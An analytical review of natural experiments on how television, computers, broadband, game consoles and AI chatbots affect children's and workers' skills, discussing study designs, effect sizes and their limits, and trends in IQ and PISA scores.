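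Norway had only its public broadcaster, NRK, until December 1981, when the government began letting private companies receive commercial channels by satellite and relay them to homes by cable. Companies had to register their networks, so the register shows when cable reached each place. Hernæs, Markussen and Røed (2019), in *Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion*, combined this register with the ability tests the army gave young men at conscription. They compared people born between 1974 and 1987 in municipalities that got cable early, late or not at all.

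Markussen summarised the working paper in *«Idiotboksen»* ("The idiot box"), a 2016 column in the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv. Each year of access to cable before the age of 18 lowered boys' IQ scores by 0.08 points. It also lowered the share of boys who had finished upper secondary school by the age of 21 by 0.3 percentage points. Girls were just as likely to finish school as before. The army did not test girls, so there is no estimate for their ability.

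The loss is about 0.005 SD per year. If it adds up evenly over 18 years, it comes to 1.4 IQ points, about a third of what Markussen says an extra year of schooling adds. School completion would fall by about five percentage points.

Cable companies started with densely populated areas because laying cable to scattered houses cost too much. Permanent differences between town and country don't affect the estimate, but it would be wrong if town boys were already falling behind for another reason. The results for girls are a partial check, because if local schools had been getting worse, girls would probably have dropped out more often too.

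The American and Norwegian results are consistent with each other, because a loss of 0.005 SD a year is well within the range that Gentzkow and Shapiro could not rule out. The studies also measured the effects of different changes. The American children went from no television to some, while the Norwegian children already had public television and gained commercial channels.

Italy's commercial network, Mediaset, grew out of local stations that Silvio Berlusconi bought in the early 1980s. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) mainly studied whether the network later helped Berlusconi win elections, but they also looked at skills. They obtained the location, height and power of the 1,710 transmitters Mediaset used in 1985. About half the population could get a good signal that year, and 98% could by the end of 1990.

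Places with good reception were richer than others, so Durante and colleagues used terrain to isolate the effect of the signal. They calculated the signal each town would have received if Italy were flat, then compared towns where that figure was the same but hills weakened the actual signal by different amounts. Their estimates therefore depend on where the hills lie, which probably has little to do with children's ability. Towns with a stronger signal still had slightly higher incomes and more educated adults, so the researchers controlled for both. Any remaining bias of this kind would more likely hide a loss in ability than falsely suggest one.

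In 2012, an OECD survey tested the literacy and numeracy of Italian adults. Among those who were under ten in 1985, a one-SD increase in signal strength was associated with scores about a quarter of an SD lower in numeracy and about a fifth of an SD lower in literacy. People who were older in 1985 showed no significant difference. This pattern looks more like never-skilling than deskilling.

These losses are suspiciously large. By 1990 the towns with early reception had received Mediaset for about seven years on average and the others for about four, so the numeracy estimate implies that three extra years of light entertainment set children back by more than a school year. The survey tested only 4,598 people of all ages, and the numeracy estimate is compatible with losses from 2 to 32 points on a scale where the average was 253. The literacy estimate could be due to chance.

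Durante and colleagues also had the army's test results for about 1.36 million men born between 1973 and 1978. On the army's scale of 1 to 7, the same increase in signal strength lowered scores by only 0.02 to 0.05 points. Even if the SD of these scores were only one point, that would be at most a fifth of the loss in the adult survey. The share of men the army rejected for very low scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. The army's scores drew partly on a personality questionnaire, so they don't measure ability alone. But because the sample is so large, they are probably a better guide than the adult survey to the size of the effect, which was small on average and larger among the lowest scorers.

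### Two digital switchovers and one small town

Between 2008 and 2012, Italy and the United Kingdom replaced analogue television with digital, one area at a time. In Italy the number of free national channels rose from 7 to almost 50. *More Channels, Lower Scores* (Caria, Checchi and colleagues, 2026) compared provinces that switched at different times, using national test results for whole year groups in primary and middle school. Digital television lowered scores by 0.08 standard deviations in literacy and 0.12 in mathematics.

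In England, by contrast, test scores rose after the switch to digital television, mainly among disadvantaged pupils. Nieto Castro (2025) found this in *Television and Academic Achievement*, using the switching dates of more than 32,000 small areas and the records of all pupils in state schools. *Digital television* (2017), a working paper on the same switchover, estimated the average gain at 0.028 SD, about a seventh of a school year.

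The best-known natural experiment of this kind took place in a Canadian town that had no television until 1973 because mountains blocked the signal. Researchers tested its children shortly before television arrived and again two years later, along with children in two similar towns that already had it. The results appeared in *The Impact of Television* (1986), edited by Tannis MacBeth Williams. Before television arrived, the town's young children read more fluently than those in the other two towns, and its older children did better on a creativity test that asked them to think of uses for everyday objects. Two years later, the lead in creativity had gone. The researchers also reported a rise in physical aggression.

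The researchers could test the children before and after, which most later studies could not. But Price and Dahl point out that three towns are too few for precise conclusions. Even if television had no effect, one of the three towns would change the most, and there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the town that had just got television. A new teacher in one school could have produced the same pattern, and testing more children in the same three towns would not solve the problem.

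### What was on, and what viewing replaced

The table sets the larger television studies side by side. "Access" means that people could receive the channels, whether or not they watched them.

| Study | What arrived | What viewing replaced | Effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentzkow and Shapiro, United States | First television, with a mixture of programmes | Radio, films, play, some reading and sleep | +0.02 SD per preschool year with a set |
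| Hernæs, Markussen and Røed, Norway | Commercial channels by cable | Reading (boys only), some educational television | −0.005 SD per year of access (boys) |
| Durante and colleagues, Italy | Commercial channels, almost all entertainment and films | Not measured | Small loss among conscripts, large but uncertain loss in the adult survey |
| Caria and colleagues, Italy | Dozens of digital channels, with more children's entertainment | Not in the published summary | −0.08 SD in literacy, −0.12 SD in mathematics |
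| Nieto Castro, England | Dozens of digital channels | Socialising linked to risky behaviour | About +0.03 SD |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what was on television. In the mid-1980s Mediaset devoted 63% of its airtime to light entertainment and 27% to films, while the Italian public broadcaster gave 34% to news and 22% to educational programmes. In Norway, cable added between 10 and 20 minutes to young people's daily viewing, and the whole increase was light entertainment. American television in 1950 also had plenty of entertainment, but it was a source of vocabulary for small children who heard little English at home.

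The other explanation is displacement, meaning that time in front of the television comes out of something else. A 1959 survey compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders there watched for about an hour and 40 minutes a day. They spent 35 fewer minutes on the radio, 33 fewer at play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep, which adds up to almost exactly the time they spent watching. The effect on a skill is then roughly

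$$\Delta S \approx h\,(v - a)$$

where $h$ is the number of hours of viewing, $v$ is what a child learns from an hour of it, and $a$ is what the child would have learned from an hour of whatever it replaced. The same programme can raise one child's score and lower another's. For a boy who would otherwise have been reading, $a$ is high and television costs him something. It can help a teenager who would otherwise have been out drinking, even if the programme teaches nothing.

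Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this within their own data. The Coleman Study had asked pupils how often anyone read to them before they started school, and Gentzkow and Shapiro used the answers to predict how much a child of a given background would have been read to. Television helped more when predicted reading was lower (p = 0.021). A year of television raised scores by about 0.09 SD for children near the bottom of this measure. The estimate was negative for those near the top, though this could be chance. The Norwegian study also found the largest losses among boys from more educated families, and in England the gains went mostly to disadvantaged pupils. The Italian conscripts fit this pattern less well, since the clearest losses were among men with the lowest scores, who were probably not giving up books.

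Comparisons between countries are open to the objection that content and displacement can be made to explain any result after the fact, because English and Italian children differ in many ways besides how they spend their evenings. The objection is weaker against the pattern by family background, which has appeared in three countries. The effect of an hour with a chatbot likewise depends on whether the student would otherwise have worked through the problems alone, copied a friend's answers or not done them at all.

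### Computer vouchers, broadband boundaries and console lotteries

Researchers have found fewer useful accidents for computers and the internet, but the ones they have found are more precise. Around the middle of the 2000s, Romania began giving low-income families vouchers worth 200 euros towards a home computer. The government ranked applicants by income and gave vouchers to the poorest. In 2011 Ofer Malamud and Cristian Pop-Eleches published a comparison of children whose families fell just below the cut-off with children whose families were just above it. This design is known as regression discontinuity, and it estimates

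$$\tau = \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid x] \;-\; \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid x]$$

where $x$ is family income, $c$ is the cut-off and $E[Y \mid x]$ is the average score of children at that income. In words, $\tau$ is the jump in average scores at the line.

The assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off. It would fail if families could find out the cut-off and understate their income to qualify. Researchers can check for this by looking for unusually many applicants just below the cut-off, or for a sudden change in parents' education there. In Romania the cut-off depended on who else applied, so it was hard for families to target.

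In Romania, children whose families won a computer voucher had lower grades than those whose families narrowly missed one. But they were better at using computers, and there was some evidence that they did better on a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Malamud and Pop-Eleches found that grades suffered less where parents had rules about homework. In the California trial of free home computers, grades did not change. The difference may come from the parents' rules, from what was on the computers (mostly games, in Romania) or from the outcome measured. Grades depend on homework and effort as well as skill, so a child's grades can fall without the child becoming less able.

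In 2015 Benjamin Faber, Rosa Sanchis-Guarner and Felix Weinhardt studied whether faster home broadband changed pupils' test results in England. Broadband over copper wire is slower when the wire to the telephone exchange is longer. Each exchange serves its own area, so two houses in the same street may connect to different exchanges, one of them much further away. The boundaries between areas are invisible, and planners drew them for telephones long before homes had internet. The researchers compared pupils on either side of more than 20,000 boundaries, using the national database of test results. Even very large jumps in speed had no effect on results, and the estimate was precise. Pupils with faster connections looked at more online content but did not study any more or less.

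This design assumes that families on the two sides of a boundary are alike, which researchers can check using school records that show which pupils are poor. It is less suited to measuring effects on a whole generation, because pupils from both sides of the street share classrooms, teachers and homework, so the comparison misses any spillover between them. Comparing neighbours makes selection less likely than comparing whole cities, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did, but the city comparison includes changes within a city and misses only nationwide ones. Faber's team also compared faster internet with slower internet, which provides little evidence about growing up without any.

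The cleanest natural experiment comes from Japan, where shops held lotteries to decide who could buy a Nintendo Switch or PlayStation 5 when the consoles were in short supply between 2020 and 2022. In a 2024 paper, Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues compared lottery winners with losers, using nearly 100,000 survey responses from people aged 10 to 69. Owning a console reduced psychological distress and raised life satisfaction by between 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations, depending on the console and the measure.

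Keen players enter more lotteries and so win more, which means that winning is random only among people who entered equally often. The researchers also had to rely on people's own reports of whether they had entered and won. A greater limitation here is that the survey measured well-being, not skill. Linking the shops' lists of entrants to exam records could have shown whether winners' school results fell, as they did in the small American trial of consoles.

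### Late answers from borrowed records

Researchers studied television's arrival in the United States, Norway and Italy using records that others had collected for other reasons, because none of them had planned their studies when television arrived.

| Technology | Arrival | First paper with results on skill | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, United States | 1941 to mid-1950s | 2006 | Industry yearbooks, census, school survey on racial inequality |
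| Cable, Norway | From 1981 | 2016 | Register of cable networks, army ability tests |
| Mediaset, Italy | 1980 to 1990 | 2010s | Mediaset's transmitter files, army tests, OECD adult survey |
| Digital television, England | 2008 to 2012 | 2017 | Switching dates by area, national pupil records |

Some of the delay was unavoidable because the children had to grow up first, but this analysis of the American twelfth-graders was published 41 years after they sat their tests in 1965. By then they were in their late fifties, and the findings came too late to affect decisions about their childhood viewing. The findings for England came only about five years after the switchover ended, because schools already recorded every pupil's results and a list of the switchover dates was available. Even this faster method requires a technology to reach different places at different times, and chatbots reached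 most countries within weeks of each other.

The borrowed records also limited what the researchers could find out. The Coleman Study tested pupils only once, so researchers couldn't check whether scores in the cities that got television late were already following a different trend before it arrived. The Norwegian army tested only men. Italy ended compulsory military service in 2005, so researchers can't use the army's test to compare people who grew up during the digital switchover with those who grew up with the first commercial channels.

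## Natural experiments with AI in universities, workplaces and countries

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and students in Madrid and Ohio could open accounts on the same day. Television had spread across American cities over more than a decade, but chatbots needed no transmitters. People also use chatbots privately on their own phones, so no register shows who started when. Developers release new versions every few weeks, so two students who have each used a chatbot for a year may have used tools of very different quality.

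People who don't use AI are also becoming harder to find. In *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026) surveyed students at a leading Israeli university in spring 2025 and put adoption at 100% by the previous autumn. Researchers therefore can't estimate how those students would have done without AI by comparing them with non-users at the same university.

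Researchers have had to find differences in exposure elsewhere. At universities, they mostly compare kinds of work. Students can use a chatbot to write a take-home essay but not in a supervised exam, so if they are using AI, results on the two should diverge after November 2022. This is the difference-in-differences method that television researchers used, with tasks in place of cities. The same students do both kinds of work, so if AI makes them less patient or worse at reading, their results will fall on both and the comparison will miss the decline.

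### Grades in courses open to AI

Hausman and her colleagues counted an Israeli course as open to AI if at least 40% of the grade came from presentations and work done at home, and as closed if at most 10% did. They had grades for about 37,000 students from 2018 to 2024. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied about 507,000 grades in 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, and measured how much of each course's required work was writing or coding. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* used an AI model to read 36,357 syllabuses from a public university in the American Midwest and work out how much of each final grade came from work that instructors couldn't watch.

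| University | Comparison | Change in grades after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Courses open to AI against courses closed to it | +0.6 to +1.3 points out of 100 |
| Texas | A course with only writing and coding tasks against one with none | +0.12 on a 4-point scale |
| American Midwest | A course graded only on unwatched work against one with none | +0.01 to +0.07 on a 4-point scale |

These changes are small. In the Midwest, neighbouring grades such as B− and B are about 0.3 points apart, and average grades were already rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic. But the averages can hide larger shifts. In Texas, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in the most exposed courses, and in Israel, the chance of failing a course open to AI fell by about 30%.

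The Midwestern estimate is a range because of the pandemic. From 2020 to 2022, grades in courses with more unwatched work were about 0.06 points lower, relative to other courses, than they had been before. If that dip had ended by 2023, the right baseline is the years before the pandemic, and AI raised grades by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the dip would have continued without AI, the right baseline is the pandemic years, and AI raised grades by 0.07 points. It isn't possible to tell from the data which assumption holds. The Israeli result is also uncertain, because the effect for 2023–24 was no longer significant when Hausman's team fixed each course's openness to AI at its level before ChatGPT.

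#### Why these grades can't measure skill

Even a perfectly estimated rise in take-home grades would not show whether students had learned more or less. Suppose a chatbot does a share $s$ of a student's take-home work, and would score $A$ if it did all of it. If the student's unaided score is $U$, the grade is roughly

$$H = (1-s)\,U + s\,A$$

Suppose a student would have scored 80 before AI, but AI now does a fifth of the work at a standard of 95 and the student's unaided score has fallen to 78. The grade is 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 95 = 81.4, so it has risen by 1.4 points, about the size of the Israeli effect, while the student has become 2 points worse. The grade would be the same if the student had improved to 81 and used AI for only 3% of the work.

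The pattern in Texas suggests that much of the rise came from AI doing the work. Chirikov found larger increases where homework counted for more of the grade. Better learning should have raised exam results too. Courses with more oral presentations, which AI can't give for the student, saw no increase. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a randomized trial of a mathematics tutor, where homework scores rose and exam scores didn't.

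The Midwestern researchers also checked whether grades still reflect what students could do before university. Before the pandemic, each extra 100 points on the SAT, a university admissions test, was associated with a grade about 0.21 points higher. That link has not detectably weakened in courses open to AI. This is some reassurance for employers who read transcripts, but it is weak evidence about skill, because students' ranking would stay the same if every student learned 10% less.

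### From take-home work to supervised exams

In spring 2026 an economics professor at Brown University became suspicious of high marks on a take-home midterm and held the final exam under supervision. Among the 59 students who finished the course, the average fell from 95.7 to 48.8. If both exams had measured the same ability, students who did well on the first should mostly have done well on the second. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) found no detectable link between the two sets of marks, although its test had a better than 90% chance of detecting a link of the expected strength if one existed. The analysis could not identify which students, if any, had used AI. The final may also have been harder, so the 47-point drop doesn't measure AI's contribution, let alone any loss of skill.

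A Norwegian business school made a similar change on a larger scale. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) covers 1,066 students who took a compulsory course on organisations and leadership between 2021 and 2025. The exam was a take-home through 2024, and 3% to 6% of students failed each year. In 2025 the school replaced it with a supervised exam, and 18.4% failed. The share of A grades barely changed.

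The failure rate on the take-home exam was already low in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, which weakens the researchers' suggestion that weaker students had come to depend on AI. If AI had been helping weaker students pass, failures should have dropped clearly after 2022, but they rose slightly until 2023 before falling in 2024. The new exam also banned books and notes, and added a time limit and the stress of an exam hall. These changes could account for most of the extra failures. To separate their effect from that of losing AI, the school would need results from a supervised exam in the same course before 2022.

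#### Following students into their second year

Hausman's team followed students into later courses, which the other two university studies did not do. They compared the second-year grades of students who started university before and after ChatGPT's release. The later group scored 0.93 points higher out of 100 in courses open to AI, but 0.51 points lower in courses closed to AI, which rely on lab work and supervised exams.

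That second figure is the closest any of the three studies comes to measuring unaided skill, and it is not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2. Before the researchers adjusted for course type, the gap was 9.2 points, so nearly all of it came from differences between the courses the two groups took. An adjustment that removes nine points could easily be wrong by half a point. Hausman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that experience with AI "undermines" basic skills, which is too strong for this result.

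The result also doesn't show that AI did no harm. The data end in summer 2024, so the exposed students must have started in 2022–23, when few people used chatbots for much. The team estimates a rise that year of about 1 point from having AI available and 3.5 points from using it, which implies that under a third of students used it because it was available. Marking to a fixed distribution would also hide a decline, because the average can't fall however little the class knows. The university has since admitted students who had chatbots for most of secondary school, and their second-year exams would be more informative.

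#### Word problems and graphs

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) used supervised mathematics tests from ALEKS, an online learning platform that serves more than four million students a year. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, with graph-plotting questions, which are much harder to give to a chatbot because students have to move points on the screen.

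Before ChatGPT, the time students spent on word problems and on graph problems followed similar trends. Afterwards, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems over eleven quarters. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and ten- and eleven-year-olds showed no change. This age pattern fits AI being the cause, since older students do more work alone.

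The researchers measured skill with the platform's placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student takes. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. One question in thirty is an extra that the software assigns regardless of how well the student is doing, so changes in how the software chooses questions can't distort the results. On these extra questions, the odds of getting a word problem right relative to graph problems fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home.

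If students used to get 60% of the word problems right, a 25% fall in the odds would lower that to about 53%. This is a loss of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.32. The supervised result is based on only 6,698 answers to 66 questions.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could make scores worse under supervision and better without it. The rise at home is very hard to explain otherwise, but it only shows that students use AI during unsupervised tests. The fall under supervision could have a separate cause, such as a decline in reading, which would lower scores on word problems more than on graph problems whether or not students had used AI to practise. The placement data begin in mid-2020, so the whole period before ChatGPT falls during the pandemic and its aftermath, which is a poor baseline for studying schooling. The students whose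 practice time fell were not the ones who took the placement test, and the researchers never observed anyone using AI.

Even so, this is better evidence on unaided skill than any of the grade studies, because the test was supervised and the questions stayed the same. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform. Graph problems are also becoming less useful as a comparison, because AI systems can now read graphs and operate a web browser.

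### A Chinese county with exam records

The largest reported losses come from a study in which students chose when to start using AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) used monthly exam results for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked the students when they had first used AI, and about 80% said they had used it. The researchers compared the change in each user's marks after first use with the change among students who had never used AI.

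Six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took them about 45 minutes instead of 64, but their marks in closed-book monthly exams were 20% lower. Students who had used AI for two years or more scored 24% lower in the national high school entrance exam and 18% lower in the university entrance exam.

Before they started using AI, the students who took it up had almost exactly the same marks as those who never did, and the two groups' marks had moved in parallel. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of selection, in which weaker students turn to AI. Some students might still have started using AI because they had lost interest in school, in which case their marks would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that falls of 20% in six months are extremely rare among students who don't use AI, and that they found only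 five such cases. They also checked for spillovers, which few studies do, and found that non-users did no worse when more of their classmates used AI.

The losses are so large that they are hard to believe. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.18 in the Turkish trial, where students had a chatbot that gave them answers. The researchers point out that averaging over seven to nine subjects shrinks the spread of scores, so the fall would be about half as large for a single subject, but that is still 0.7 SD. Scores change easily on monthly exams because they cover recent lessons, but the losses are just as large on the entrance exams, which cover several years of work.

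The two-year figures also depend on an unusual group. A student with two years of use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, when ChatGPT was banned in mainland China, Doubao (one of the most popular Chinese chatbots) had not yet launched, and very few students in the county were using AI. Across all users, most of whom had started more recently, the researchers found entrance exam marks 5% to 7% lower than those of non-users with similar earlier results. This gap, around 0.3 to 0.5 SD, is still large but more believable.

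Every student in the province takes the same entrance exams, so comparing the county's average with those of places where fewer students used AI would help to settle whether the effect is real. If four-fifths of the county's students lost even 6%, its average should have dropped by nearly 5% relative to those places. Another weak point is that students reported their own starting dates, in some cases two years later. Teachers had told them to check the registration dates in their AI apps first, but the researchers couldn't see whether they did, though the companies that run the chatbots have the actual dates.

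### Colonoscopies and customer support

Employers control when their staff get AI tools and introduce them at different times, so workplaces still offer some natural experiments that schools no longer do. The best-known is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes the doctors as specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced software that flags possible adenomas, but it was available only on some days. When working without it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

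The comparison covered 795 procedures before and 648 after, so the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points. A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison clinics without the software, so nobody can tell whether detection would have fallen that winter anyway, perhaps because the patients were healthier. The doctors were also busier, since total procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

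The procedures done with AI cast more doubt on the result. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so something else had probably changed, such as the patients or the time doctors had for each one. Alternatively, the doctors may have become less careful even when using AI. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

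If the fall is real, it may reflect reduced effort rather than lost ability. Three months is a short time to forget something one has done thousands of times. Budzyń's team suggested that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the software. That effect might wear off within weeks if the clinic switched the software off for good, but nobody reported what happened afterwards.

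Customer support shows the opposite pattern. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that gave some of them an AI assistant earlier than others, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents who had it resolved 15% more problems an hour. The software sometimes failed, which created an unplanned test of how agents performed without it. Tsipursky (2026), in the Skeptic magazine article *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that agents kept some of their gains during these outages, and that less experienced agents had begun to communicate more like the best ones.

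These agents could not have been using ChatGPT at home, so the comparison group was unexposed, which is now almost impossible to arrange. But the outages only interrupted an ordinary working day, so the study can't show whether an agent would still perform better a year after losing the assistant. It also covers only one kind of job in one company.

#### Why the results differ

Tsipursky suggests that feedback explains why the agents gained while the Turkish students who used the answer-giving chatbot lost. An agent edits the suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the practice. No study has tested this directly, and it doesn't obviously explain the colonoscopy results, because doctors also act on what the software shows them. But agents hear about a bad answer at once, while doctors usually never find out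 that they missed an adenoma, so they get no warning when they start looking less carefully.

Experience may matter more. The agents who gained most were new or less skilled, and the assistant exposed them to methods they didn't know. The Polish specialists had little to learn from a box drawn around a polyp, so the software could only save them effort. Agents could also keep using what they learned, such as a good phrase or a better order of questions, while detecting adenomas depends on sustained attention.

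A case with much longer exposure also suggests that people lose skills. In 2018 the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the company took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years without practice is much closer to what a generation of workers will experience than three months. But the study covered only one group, with no comparison, and forgetting a routine task doesn't mean that someone can't relearn it quickly.

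### Bans and national programmes

Italy is the only Western country to have lost ChatGPT after people had started using it. Its data protection authority acted against OpenAI at the end of March 2023, and the service was unavailable for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced Italian programmers produced more and better code in the short run, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An early version of their work also found a jump in the use of tools that get around internet blocks. Other researchers tracked the share prices of Italian companies.

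These measurements cover only a few days of output, so they mostly capture disruption. Italy's four-week ban was also too short to have a measurable effect on learning. Suppose a full school year with a chatbot lowered a user's scores by 0.2 SD, and a fifth of Italian students were using one. A ban lasting a tenth of a school year would then have raised the national average by 0.004 SD. Detecting that would take about a million students in each group, and Italy has only about half a million of each age. Schleicher reports that Italian reading scores in PISA fell by 7 points between 2022 and 2025, half the average fall in OECD countries, but the ban can't be the reason Italy's scores fell less.

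Longer blocks don't provide an unexposed group either, because people mostly switch to other chatbots. Chinese students can't officially use ChatGPT, but AI use in the county Strömberg studied reached 80% with Chinese chatbots.

National school programmes are hard to use as natural experiments because they give students something most of them already have. Estonia's programme, TI-Hüpe ("AI Leap"), began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades, and planned to add vocational schools a year later. The government chose who went first by grade and type of school, not at random. Comparing the first participants with those due to join a year later therefore means comparing academic students with vocational students, and both groups can use chatbots at home.

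PISA tested Estonian fifteen-year-olds in spring 2025. Most were ninth-graders, and those who went on to academic upper secondary school started the programme a few months later. The PISA scores (527 in science and 499 in reading) predate the programme, so they could be a baseline. The first participants take their final state exams in spring 2027, and the PISA year group follows in 2028. Comparing those results with earlier years would show whether unaided skills had changed, but it would not separate the programme's effect from that of chatbots students use on their own.

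The contrast between regions is sharper in South Korea, which introduced AI textbooks for mathematics, English and computing in March 2025. Two months earlier, the education ministry had dropped its plan to make them compulsory, so schools could choose. Nearly every school in Daegu adopted them, while fewer than one in ten did in Sejong. This difference in exposure is as large as any in the television studies. But parliament removed the textbooks' official status in August, after one term. The software also set exercises adapted to each student, which is different from having a chatbot write an essay. The regions that adopted the textbooks were those whose education officials favoured them, and their schools may differ in other ways.

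### Where an estimate of skill could still come from

More data won't improve comparisons of take-home and exam-based courses, because the marks being compared partly reflect AI help. The same universities could produce useful estimates if they reported exam marks separately from coursework marks. The Israeli records that Hausman's team used already contain both. The team is also linking students to tax data, which would show their later earnings, though earnings also depend on how well people work with AI.

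Colonoscopy is probably the best setting for measuring deskilling among adults. Clinics buy AI detection software in different years, and many health systems already record each doctor's detection rate. Researchers could compare doctors at clinics that adopted the software early and late, over years instead of months, and see whether detection recovers when the software is off. They would need records of which procedures used AI and some clinics that still don't have it, both of which are easier to find now than in 2030.

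Among children, the remaining differences are mostly in how they use chatbots and when they started. Both depend on family and motivation, which also confound comparisons of users and non-users. A government could create a fair comparison for a new school tool by introducing it by lottery, but not for the chatbots already on students' phones.

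## Trends in test scores from one birth cohort to the next

Even when almost everyone uses AI, researchers can compare people with others who were the same age in an earlier year. This comparison costs little because governments already repeat similar tests every few years. It also captures spillovers that trials miss, such as lighter homework. The drawback is that the tests change between years, as do many things besides AI use.

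### The rise and fall of IQ scores

IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century. Researchers call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who showed in the 1980s that people kept scoring above the averages of earlier generations on the same tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from 31 countries and found gains of just under 3 points a decade, or about 0.19 standard deviations.

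Flynn argued that these gains came from longer schooling and more abstract work, which had taught people the kind of reasoning needed to score well. He didn't take the gains literally, since a century of them would mean that the average person in 1910 had an IQ of about 72 by today's standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Scores can therefore rise for decades without people's other abilities improving as much, and presumably they can also fall without other abilities declining as much.

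In Norway, the army has given young men much the same ability test for decades. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then declined. One kind of explanation is about which families have children. The average would fall, even with no change within any family, if less able parents had more children or if immigrants brought up with different schooling made up more of each birth cohort. The other kind is about the environment in which children grow up.

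In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg separated the two by comparing brothers, using the scores of conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. In simplified form, their model is

$$IQ_{if} = \alpha_f + \delta_b + \theta_o + \varepsilon_{if}$$

where $\alpha_f$ captures everything the sons of family $f$ share, $\delta_b$ is the effect of being born in year $b$, and $\theta_o$ is the effect of birth order, since younger brothers score slightly lower in any period. Some brothers are two years apart and others ten, which makes it possible to tell birth order from birth year. If a changing mix of families had caused the decline, $\delta_b$ would be flat. Instead, the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families, at about the same size as in the whole population.

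That rules out family composition as the main cause but leaves every environmental cause that could differ between an older and a younger brother, including schooling, television, computer games, reading habits and health. The Norwegian cable television study gives an idea of how much television could explain. Press reports put the decline at about seven IQ points a generation, which would be 3.7 points between men born in 1975 and men born in 1991. Cable lowered boys' scores by about 1.4 points over 18 years of access. Even if nobody born in 1975 had cable and everybody born in 1991 had it from birth, it would explain only about two-fifths of the fall.

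Scores for different abilities can also move in different directions. Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues (2023) analysed online tests that nearly 400,000 American adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning and number series fell, while scores for rotating shapes in the mind rose. The mix of people who volunteer for online tests may have changed over those years, so this is weaker evidence than the army data. All of these declines came before chatbots were widely used, so chatbots can't have caused them.

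### School pupils and adults since 2012

PISA shows the clearest recent decline among students. According to the OECD, scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading, 22 in mathematics and 7 in science between 2015 and 2025. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that reading scores fell by 14 points and mathematics by 9 between 2022 and 2025. Science fell by 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Hundreds of thousands of students took the test, but part of the uncertainty comes from linking one round's questions to the next, and testing more students doesn't reduce that part.

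Results varied widely between countries. In reading, Latvia lost 45 points in three years and Israel 38, while Jordan and the Philippines gained 20 and Türkiye 16. Scotland's scores did not change significantly in any subject. The largest gain was in Uzbekistan, where the average science score rose by 83 points, according to the country table in the OECD's *Executive Summary*. That is equivalent to about four years of schooling in three years, so learning alone is unlikely to explain it. Changes in which students took the test, or in how seriously schools took it, may account for some of the gain.

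Averages from different years are comparable only if they cover the same countries. The OECD's reading average for 2025 is 461 for all its members and 463 for the 35 members whose results it can compare with 2022, which exclude Costa Rica, Luxembourg and Spain. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century due to surge in screen time* (2026) reports a fall from 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, probably for the 23 members with results in every round. Subtracting the all-member figure of 461 from 501 would give a fall of 40 points instead of 35, purely because the 461 average includes more countries.

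In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of pupils for decades. Eighth-graders' average reading score peaked at 268 in 2013, fell to 263 by 2019 and reached 258 in 2024, so half the decline came before the pandemic. In mathematics, eighth-graders lost 8 points between 2019 and 2022 and then stayed level. American PISA mathematics scores followed a similar pattern, falling 13 points in the 2022 round and not changing significantly since, according to K-12 Dive. If AI were already eroding pupils' mathematical skills on a large scale, scores would probably have fallen further, though recovery from the pandemic could be hiding such an effect.

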